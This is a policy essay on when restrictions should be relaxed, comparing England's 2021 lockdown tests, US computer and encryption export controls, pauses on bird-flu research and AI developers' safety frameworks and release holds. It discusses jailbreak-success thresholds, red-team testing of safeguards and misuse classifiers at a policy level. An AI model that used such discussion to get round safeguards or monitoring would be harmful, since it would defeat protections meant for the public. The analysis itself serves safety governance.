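Catherine Haddon of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, criticised the tests as vague on the day the plan came out. In *The government's Covid lockdown roadmap points to an uncertain journey*, she argued that their vagueness gave ministers flexibility but also exposed them to political pressure and lobbying. She thought the five weeks were probably a compromise between people who wanted longer to assess the evidence and people who needed certainty sooner.

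The last step, which would end most remaining restrictions, could not happen before 21 June. By then the more transmissible Delta variant made up 96% of recently sequenced cases. In the COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), an internal paper dated 14 June, officials rated the first two tests as met, the third as "uncertain" and the fourth as "not met". They estimated that infections were doubling about every 13 days, and possibly every 7. Over the four weeks needed to see the effect of a step, infections would multiply by about 4.5 at the slower rate and by 16 at the faster one.

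Ministers postponed the step by four weeks, to 19 July, with a review after two weeks in case the data improved sooner. They based the length of the delay on modelling, in which four weeks of additional vaccination cut the peak of infections leading to hospital admission by 30–50%, a shorter delay achieved much less, and a longer one added little.

On 12 July the government announced that all four tests had been met, although infections were still rising. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4*, England had 28,421 new positive cases and 461 hospital admissions. But health workers had given nearly 7 million vaccine doses during the delay, and two thirds of adults would have had both doses by the 19th. Delta was still spreading, but the government considered the fourth test now met because it judged that it could manage the variant. In *PM statement at coronavirus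 press conference* (2021), Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said that day that there was "no easy answer or obvious date for unlocking".

The tests gave ministers a reason to stop in June, and ministers had announced that reason four months earlier, before they knew it would be inconvenient. The tests did not set the length of the delay, which came from modelling, and ministers still had to judge how much pressure on hospitals was unsustainable and when a variant had fundamentally changed the risks. Someone more cautious could have concluded from the July figures that the third test was still uncertain. The five-week interval required much less interpretation.

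The plan was still a clear improvement on 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* that none of the UK's four governments had an exit strategy when they entered the first lockdown. The inquiry credits all four with learning from earlier lockdowns when they delayed relaxing restrictions because of the Delta variant. It also concludes that their approach in the second half of 2021 was risky, and would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or if Omicron, which arrived that winter, had been as severe as earlier variants.

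### From infections to AI misuse

Austin's researchers had much better data than anyone has about AI misuse. *Real-time pandemic surveillance using hospital admissions and mobility data* combined comprehensive hospital records with mobile phone location data to forecast demand for hospital care three weeks ahead. Infections also follow known dynamics, since today's patients caught the virus from earlier ones.

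Serious AI misuse is rare and partly hidden, so a period without detected attacks is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a model contributes to one serious attack a year, and relaxing its safeguards raises the rate to four. The chance of no attacks in the next 12 weeks is still about 40%, compared with 79% if the rate had stayed at one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below four a year, the developer needs about 39 weeks without an attack. If it detects only half of all attacks, it needs about 78 weeks without detecting one. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 about five months after Fable 5, so a developer might release a model's successor well before it has this much evidence about the original.

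The threat can also jump when a new model appears. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles results from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The two models it lists from February 2026 each failed to complete the attack in ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it six times, up from three in the institute's first evaluation.

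Counting only completed attacks would have given a developer no warning, but the average number of steps completed had already risen from 11 for the Claude model of November 2025 to 16 for its February successor before both April models reached 22. The average is the more useful indicator because it rises earlier, just as hospital admissions rose before intensive-care beds filled.

Small samples can't support precise thresholds. Two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 56%, and even zero in ten is consistent with a rate as high as about 31%. A rule that tightened restrictions at 20% but not at 15% would mostly respond to luck. The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow, so Anterola and colleagues would fix that amount in advance. They propose stronger safeguards once a model's completion rate is distinguishable from zero, which under their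 statistical method takes a single success.

A capability threshold is a reasonable trigger for tightening restrictions when evidence is weak, but it gives no guidance on relaxing them. A finished model keeps its abilities, so any case for relaxing restrictions has to rest on a change in another part of the threat. Commey calls such a threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule" because two equally capable models can justify different restrictions.

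Anterola and colleagues also estimated that keeping the additional cyber damage from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting its exposure to misuse to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. They started from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would move the target from about 7.5% to 0.75%. They make clear that many of the other inputs are their own assumptions. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support any number.

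Thresholds for AI therefore cannot be optimised as finely as Austin's were. Justifying a trigger of 120 rather than 90 requires a tested model of how the threat grows and reliable data to fit it to. Austin had both and still had to recalculate its triggers within months.

Separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing are still useful, because a developer can set them with only a rough estimate of how noisy the measurements are. It might tighten if more than 2% of testers' attempts get past a safeguard, and relax only once it is confident that the rate is below 0.5%. A handful of successes in the first hundred attempts would justify tightening, while relaxing would require about 600 failed attempts in a row, using techniques that differ enough for the attempts to count as separate.

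Minimum intervals between steps also carry over to AI, provided they apply only to relaxing. A new jailbreak can spread in a day, so a developer has to be free to tighten immediately. As in England, the length of the interval should depend on how long the effects of the last step take to appear. Waiting for real attacks could take longer than the model stays in use, so the interval has to be long enough to collect evidence that arrives sooner, such as blocked attempts and reports of new jailbreaks.

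## Kinds of relaxation criteria and what makes one usable

A relaxation criterion is a condition that, when met, permits or requires someone to loosen a restriction. The condition can be a threshold for jailbreak success, but governments have also tied relaxation to dates, promises, committee reports and competitors' products. If meeting the criterion only permits relaxation, officials can still wait as long as they like.

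### Six kinds of criterion

| Kind | The restriction loosens when | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A fixed day arrives | The threat may be just as high on that day |
| Lower threat | Measurements show that the danger has fallen | Nobody can measure it well enough, or nobody wants the blame for saying so |
| Repair | The developer fixes the defect that prompted the restriction | Other defects of the same kind remain |
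| Better safeguard | A protection exists that did not exist before | It never arrives, or officials accept a plan for it instead |
| Approval | An independent body agrees | The body delays, or has no standard of its own to apply |
| Availability | Equivalent products exist beyond the restriction's reach | The danger hasn't fallen, and sellers supply most of the evidence of equivalence |

Of the six kinds of criteria, a date is the only one certain to be met, which is why legislators like it. A repair is usually the quickest to check. When Anthropic built a classifier in June 2026 against the technique that had prompted the government's controls, testers could check it by trying the technique again.

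Most restrictions combine several criteria, and the chance of relaxation depends heavily on whether officials require all of them or any one. Suppose each of four independent criteria has a 70% chance of being met within a year. If officials require all four, the chance of relaxation within the year is 0.7^4, or 24%. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.3^4, or 99%. In 2021, England required all four of its tests to be met.

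### Computers and foreign availability

The United States has a detailed version of the availability criterion for products it controls for national security reasons. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company can ask the Commerce Department to lift a control because foreign buyers can already get the product elsewhere. The department must then establish that the alternative is of comparable quality, that it comes from outside the United States, that the country in question can obtain it, and that there is enough of it to make the control ineffective. For a country such as China, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs.

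The Secretary of Commerce has four months to decide a company's request. If the secretary finds that the product is available from foreign suppliers, the licence requirement ends unless the president overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, during which the government must negotiate with the supplying countries to cut off the supply. The president can extend it by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, the licence requirement ends. If the foreign supply later disappears, the department can reopen the question.

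Presidents used a less formal process for computers. The government required licences for machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and raised the limit as computers improved. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the changes. The figures below from 1996 onwards are for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

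| Year of the change | Limit for civilian users (MTOPS) | Limit for military users (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The last limit was 974 times the first. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase to Congress by reporting on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, repeatedly found the justifications inadequate.

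In 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* reported that these countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers knew of no sales they had lost there to foreign rivals. In February 2000, GAO told Congress that it could not assess the 1999 increase because officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the system no longer worked, because buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. The increase in the limit to 85,000 MTOPS also lacked an adequate justification, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2001).

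The last increase was based on a forecast in the president's report of December 2001, which named ten companies and predicted that machines of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making such a machine in May 2002. The forecast had come from the industry, and Commerce had not studied foreign availability. Its officials said that companies had already made their case informally and that the department lacked the resources for such studies. Defense officials told GAO that the limit was based on the market and on what the government thought it could control. Computers at or below that limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

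The State Department conceded that the justification had gaps but replied that clustering had made control futile anyway, much as GAO had said in 2000. However, a cluster of 70,000 MTOPS doesn't show that a limit of 190,000 MTOPS is pointless, and the Defense Department had concluded in an October 2001 analysis that clusters were less capable than comparable single machines.

Even so, the presidents were right to raise the limit. According to the Arms Control Association, a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, and Intel expected to sell chips above 5,000 MTOPS the next year. A limit of 2,000 would soon have required licences for office computers. The presidents' mistake was to rely on forecasts of availability when officials already had a procedure for checking it.

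### Encryption and the promise of key recovery

The government did the opposite with encryption. In 1996 President Clinton determined that exporting encryption could harm national security even where foreign companies sold comparable products, and he exempted encryption from the foreign availability rules. He also argued that nobody could debate the facts in public or in court without exposing classified information.

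The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) offered exporters a different bargain. The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an eavesdropper who tries them all needs 65,536 (2^16) times as many guesses for a 56-bit key as for a 40-bit one. Companies could export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they promised to build or market key-recovery products, which let officials with legal authority read a message without the user's knowledge. Every six months, the bureau would check each company's progress against the milestones in its plan and decide whether to renew its permission.

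The bureau judged companies partly on good-faith efforts, such as their research and marketing plans, so a company could meet its milestones without any customer abroad using key recovery. Revoking the permission would have had limited effect, because exporters could still support their existing customers after 1998 and, with a licence, sell them more.

On 31 December 1998, the day the permission was due to end, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) let the exports continue and abolished both the key-recovery plans and the six-month reviews. In January 2000 the government went much further and allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to non-government users after a technical review, except in seven countries it classed as sponsors of terrorism. Commerce Secretary William Daley attributed the change to the "marketplace realities" that American companies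 faced abroad, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000).

Within a little over three years, the government had relaxed its controls, largely because of what was available on the market, which it had ruled out as a consideration in 1996. Key recovery, the safeguard it had sought in exchange, never became a general requirement, to the relief of people who thought it endangered privacy. Because the formal criteria excluded availability, no procedure required anyone to prove it before the government relaxed the controls on that basis.

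### Two pauses in biology

Biologists and their funders have also had to decide when to end a restriction on their own experiments. In late 2011, two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human infection. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, the teams' lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days.

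Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues write in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (2013) that the moratorium was meant to give researchers time to explain the public-health benefits of the work and describe the safety measures, and to give governments time to review their policies. None of these aims required the experiments to become safer. The researchers extended the pause and ended it after a year, declaring that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others".

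The United States, which had funded both experiments, had not finished its review. In WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*, Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, says officials might take another one, two or three years, and asks, "how long do you want us to wait?" His complaint was reasonable, since nobody had given him a date, but the American framework for funding such work came out less than a month later. The people who wanted to resume the work had made the decision themselves, and CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports a more basic objection from Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist. He called the decision "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits.

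The second pause began in October 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 samples. The government stopped funding what it called gain-of-function research, experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until a broad deliberation produced a new government policy (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

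The deliberation included two symposia, a commissioned analysis of risks and benefits, and recommendations from an advisory board in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, but each department needed its own review process before resuming funding. The health department adopted one that December. NIH, the department's main research agency, then ended its pause after just over three years with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). The pause stayed in force at departments that never adopted a process.

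The first pause was therefore meant to last until a discussion had taken place, and the second until a policy was in place. The second condition was much clearer, and a policy can reduce danger if officials apply it to the right projects. Epstein's figures raise doubts about whether they did. By 2024 the health department had reviewed only four proposals under the new process. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Unless respondents misunderstood the definition, as some may have, most research of the kind that prompted the pause was not being reviewed under the new process.

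### Five tests of a usable criterion

These cases suggest that a usable criterion should be observable, attainable, hard to game, and tied to the original reason for the restriction, and that a named person or body should decide whether it has been met.

People who disagree about the policy should still be able to agree on whether someone has met the condition. "Widely available" failed this test because an auditor with full access to the evidence couldn't tell what would count as meeting it. A condition doesn't always need a number. For example, it is easy to check whether a review framework has been published. A precise threshold is useless if nobody can measure the thing it applies to.

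A criterion is attainable if someone can describe a realistic course of events that would fulfil it. Otherwise the restriction is permanent, even if it is called temporary. A permanent restriction may be justified when the danger is great enough, but whoever imposes it should then openly defend it as permanent. An attainable criterion can also give companies a reason to fix the problem, since they know what they would gain.

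One can check whether a criterion is tied to the original reason for a restriction by asking whether it could be met while the danger stayed the same, and whether the danger could disappear while it remained unmet. A date fails both tests. The criterion for ending the gain-of-function pause could fail the first, because a department can adopt a framework and then apply it to hardly anything.

Anyone who gains from relaxation will look for the easiest way to meet the condition, which was to write a good plan in the case of key recovery and to make a confident forecast in the case of fast computers. People who gain from the restriction can also game the condition, for example by delaying a review that would end the restriction. One defence is to have someone without a stake collect the evidence, and another is to test results rather than effort.

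Finally, someone with access to the evidence has to decide by a deadline whether the condition has been met. Under the foreign availability rules, the Secretary of Commerce decides. In 2012 nobody was responsible for deciding, so the researchers did it themselves.

| Criterion | Observable | Attainable | Tied to the reason | Hard to game | Named decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign availability, as written | Yes | Yes | Partly: it shows futility, not safety | Mostly | Yes |
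| Key-recovery plans, 1996 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Bird-flu moratorium, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |

The tests conflict because the right condition, that the threat has fallen, is very hard to observe, while a date is easy to observe but unrelated to the danger. The usual remedy is a measurable substitute that rarely changes unless the danger does. For a restriction on exploit-writing, a government might promise to relax it by one step once its own testers have failed to get past the safeguards in 600 attempts using at least 20 unrelated techniques, and to publish a decision within 30 days of the last attempt. A developer could still train its safeguards on the techniques it expects, so the testers would have to keep some of theirs secret.

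### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last at least until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports their doing so. It would restrict development rather than access, but the same five tests apply.

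Neither condition is observable as written. If 80% of a thousand researchers said that superintelligence would be safe, one reader would see a broad consensus where another would see 200 experts warning of disaster. Scientists can also agree without thinking the risk is low. If every researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, they would agree completely, but hardly anyone would call the project safe.

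People disagree about whether the conditions can be met. Scientists would have to be confident about a system that nobody has built, and some of the evidence might come only from building something close to it. Supporters can answer that people who can't show that a machine is safe shouldn't build it, and that even a permanent prohibition could be worthwhile if human extinction is a serious possibility. That position is coherent, but it makes the first condition more a reason for the prohibition than a practical way to end it.

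The statement does much better at tying its conditions to the original reason for the prohibition. The first condition addresses the danger directly, and the second addresses a separate concern, that a few companies might impose an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it. Both conditions must be met, so a successful advertising campaign could not end the prohibition by itself. The scientific condition is easier to game, since it depends on who counts as a relevant scientist, and many of those who know the most work for companies that would profit from ending the prohibition.

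The statement doesn't specify who decides whether its two conditions are met, and nobody would have a duty to lift the prohibition even if they were. These would be serious defects in a law, but the statement is only a short public declaration. A legislature adopting it could name a scientific body, set the question and the required majority in advance, and measure public support by a referendum or a parliamentary vote. Legislators would find it much harder to agree on what experiment or proof should persuade the scientists.

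### Partial and provisional relaxation

A partial relaxation loosens a restriction for some users or uses. When the American government dropped the key-recovery plans in 1998, it also allowed exports of encryption of any strength to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and, in listed countries, to insurers, health-care providers and online merchants. The merchants could use it to take orders and payments but not for general messaging. A year later, the government extended the permission to nearly all non-government users.

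A provisional relaxation ends unless someone renews it or its conditions continue to hold. The 1996 permission for 56-bit encryption was provisional, at least on paper. Snapback is a stronger form because one party's breach of the stated conditions is enough to restore the old restriction.

The best-known example is the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Any participating state could notify the United Nations Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but because this vote was on continuing the relief, a veto would help bring the sanctions back. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

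France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got only four of the Council's 15 votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. The three governments would have lost the right to trigger snapback on 18 October, so they had to use it before then. An expiry date on a snapback clause can therefore cause the confrontation that the clause was meant to deter.

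The mechanism had other weaknesses. The United States had left the agreement in 2018 and tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but nearly all the other Council members said it no longer had the right. Iran, Russia and China rejected the 2025 reimposition as unlawful. The returning sanctions also could not undo what Iran had done in the meantime. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, while the agreement's limit was 3.67%.

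The developer of a hosted AI model could use snapback too. For example, it could relax its limits on biology but agree that the old limits return automatically after a serious jailbreak unless an outside tester confirms a fix within a week.

But the threat of snapback can discourage users from investing in a model they might lose. Suppose a hospital would spend $300,000 to build a model into its systems and would then save $20,000 a month. If the chance of losing access is 5% each month, the hospital can expect to keep the model for about 20 months and save $400,000, so the investment is worthwhile. At 10% a month, it can expect only 10 months and $200,000, so it won't start. Narrow and predictable conditions for snapback therefore make the relaxation worth more to the people it is meant to help.

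### If everyone relaxes because others have

A rival developer's release can make a restriction on AI less effective without making anyone safer. Availability elsewhere is still the most tempting criterion for relaxing restrictions because rivals catch up within months, and some developers' rules let them loosen safeguards in response to rivals' releases.

Suppose two developers each restrict a dangerous model. Relaxing either restriction would give ordinary users 10 units of benefit. The first model to become available would let attackers do 50 units of damage, while the second would add only 5, because most attackers would already have what they need.

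| Who has relaxed | Benefit | Damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| Both | 20 | 55 | −35 |

The first developer to relax does a great deal of harm, taking the outcome from 0 to −40, but it may relax anyway if it collects the revenue and others suffer the damage. The second developer then improves the outcome to −35 by relaxing too. After that, each can truthfully say that reimposing its own restriction alone would do more harm than good. Both would have to reimpose together to get back to 0, and a criterion applied to one developer at a time never gives them a reason to do so.

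The history of computer controls is consistent with this pattern. In January 2002 the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the agreement of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. The group's limit was still 28,000, but in December 2002 it adopted 190,000 too, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Computers were improving so quickly that the other countries might have raised their limit anyway. After an earlier American increase, in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit by less, to 1,500 MTOPS instead of 2,000.

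Those who favour relaxation reply that a futile restriction burdens only honest users. In the example, the second developer's restriction imposes a loss of 10 on its users and prevents only 5 in damage. This reply is correct for the second developer's decision taken alone.

Claims that a restriction is burdensome need evidence as much as claims that it is futile. American computer makers told Congress that export controls on high-performance computers only hurt them. But in 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), and it approved all but one. Some buyers would have had to wait for a licence, but few sales were lost altogether.

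The American rules on foreign availability address both arguments by requiring the government to try to remove the foreign supply before it lifts the control, and by limiting how long it can try. An AI regulator could do the same. If the rival model is hosted, its developer can still restrict it, so the regulator can try to negotiate a restriction. In the example, a successful negotiation is worth 40, compared with 5 for letting the second developer relax its restrictions. If the rival has published its weights, negotiation can no longer remove the supply, and the best available result is −35.

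The four American criteria also translate fairly directly to AI. Comparable quality means the rival model does as well on the same dangerous tasks, with the same tools and computing budget. A source outside the control is one the regulator can't restrict. Actual availability means an attacker can use the model without passing an identity check, and sufficient quantity means the attackers who matter can afford to run it. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with eight other models in June 2026 addressed comparable quality for one software flaw. Under the American procedure, a company's own comparison would only open the case, and the government would then have to gather its own evidence.

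## Developers' own conditions for wider release

Under the American rules on foreign availability, an official outside the company decides whether a control on its product should end. For most AI models, the developer makes that decision, under a policy that it wrote and can change. These policies, usually called safety frameworks, describe in detail when a model needs stronger safeguards but contain much less detail about when a safeguard can be removed.

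### Safeguards tied to capability

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. The developer picks a few dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and tests new models against those thresholds. If a model has crossed a threshold, or may have, the developer applies stronger safeguards to it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the use of AI to improve AI. A model at the "High" threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold could open up new routes, and it needs safeguards during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, and a board committee oversees them. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach.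 According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting it by August because its models were reaching thresholds mostly drawn up in 2023.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its framework, it can put a model that has reached one on general release only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

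For a long time, Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the ordinary standard, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make weapons, such as biological weapons. The third edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around published risk reports and a roadmap of safety work, and covers the levels in an appendix.

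Each company has some route to weaker safeguards:

| Framework | Possible ground for weaker safeguards | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spring 2025 | The model turns out to be far enough below the threshold | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | The company's leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
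| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A revised safety case supports them | A governance body inside the company |

These grounds allow the company to relax a safeguard but do not require it to. A customer who thought a safeguard had become pointless could not use any of these grounds to demand a decision.

### When a rival releases first

OpenAI added its provision on rivals in April 2025, with four conditions. The company would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

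Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision, quoting Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. The obvious fear is a race in which each company cites the other to justify weakening its own safeguards. The last condition, that a company's safeguards remain more protective than its rival's, prevents an endless race, since two companies can't each be more protective than the other. But the least careful company still determines how far safeguards can fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of harmful requests and the rival's block 60%. OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet the condition. If the rival has published its model's weights, and anyone can remove the safeguards, almost any protection would be enough.

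The limit on overall risk is then the main constraint, and it depends on how assessors interpret the word "meaningfully". In the earlier example of two developers, the first release did 50 units of damage and the second added 5. Assessors could disagree about whether that extra tenth is negligible or a serious harm. The duty to announce an adjustment is easier to enforce, because anyone can see whether OpenAI has made an announcement.

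Anthropic had a similar provision in 2024. According to a footnote reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic's 2026 policy has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

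Companies can relax a requirement more simply by amending the framework. In May 2025, eight days before it first used ASL-3, Anthropic changed that standard so that its security measures no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge not to train a model unless adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but was concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

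Anthropic's board has to approve such amendments, and the company publishes each new version with a log of the changes. Outsiders can therefore see that a requirement has become weaker, but the company does not need evidence about the threat before weakening it.

### The ASL-3 precaution of May 2025

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, although it had not established that the model needed them. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for requiring them, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%.

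In its report on the safeguards, Anthropic reasoned that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks, which would work on many questions. Classifiers checked conversations as they happened, and slower, more powerful ones looked for jailbreaks afterwards.

Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional. It would keep testing Opus 4, and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. How much evidence that would take can be seen in an earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, under which the ASL-2 standard was appropriate for a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could therefore add the safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but needed a clear margin below the threshold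 to do without them. This is hysteresis, though the margin was not given as a number.

There is no public sign that Anthropic relaxed these protections. It released its next leading models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, with the same ones. The smaller Haiku 4.5 was released in October 2025 under ASL-2, so the lower standard was still available to a model whose test results supported it.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a laboratory trial with novices that provided better evidence about models of Opus 4's generation. It found no significant benefit from using them, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. By then Anthropic was concerned about newer models. In August 2026 it reported that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities that "they could not find anywhere else".

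The precaution gave Anthropic a year of practice with classifiers before it had a model that clearly needed them. That is a good argument for having acted early, but it doesn't show whether Opus 4 itself was dangerous. Nobody had a strong reason to find out, because removing the safeguards from an old model would have helped few customers, and removing them wrongly could have been disastrous.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

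The hold on Claude Mythos Preview had a clearer ending. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by keeping models of this class from general release between February and June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the post.

On 2 June Anthropic still considered it a major challenge to make safeguards both strong and precise. A week later, Anthropic said in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that it had been improving the safeguards for months and that they were now "robust enough for a general release". It promised to reduce false alarms after the launch.

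The model was no less dangerous than before, and the same announcement still described a substantial risk from models of this class. But Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards around it, partly by making them less precise, so it could meet its condition much sooner than its 2 June statement had suggested.

The criterion for relaxing the restriction, "robust enough", was attainable and closely tied to the reason for the hold, but nobody outside Anthropic could observe whether the company had met it. Without an agreed numerical threshold, Anthropic and the US government could look at the same safeguards in June and reach opposite decisions about whether the model should be available.

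### Loosening after release

Anthropic kept its promise to reduce false alarms by loosening Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, but it did not do so because the threat had fallen. In the announcement, Anthropic cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that access to frontier AI could speed them up.

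Anthropic based the change on a more accurate classifier. It checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on research with both good and bad uses, but it published no figure for the harmful requests each version missed. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company that the change did not help attackers.

The company also said its next step would be to build a trusted access route for researchers, and that professional biology and drug development would stay blocked until then. It has since opened a verification programme for life scientists. Whether such a route exists is easy to observe, but the company gave no date for building it.

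A later model, Fable 5.1, had 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this was partly because users could now search for software vulnerabilities with it, though they still couldn't develop exploits. A developer can reduce false alarms this way without making its classifier more accurate. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 requests a day, 400 of them from programmers looking for flaws in their own code. If the developer allows all searches for flaws, false alarms fall by 40%, but there is also less protection against people looking for flaws to attack. Allowing these searches may be the right decision, especially once rival models can find the same flaws, but it changes what the developer permits and so needs a different justification from a gain in accuracy.

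### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced several new restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on developers' choices, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He considers a general pause in development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants the law to set a slower pace and offers the company's own measures as first steps towards that.

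The six-week delay applies to the training of a model that doesn't exist yet. The pause in releases is separate and has no fixed length. Some press reports confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release.

| Measure | What Anthropic is holding back | What ends the restriction | How precise that is |
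|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training its next model | January at the earliest, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | An exact earliest month, but no standard for "satisfied" |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers good enough for more capable models | No date and no figure |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | No date and no figure |
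| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days pass | Exact, apart from what counts as such research |

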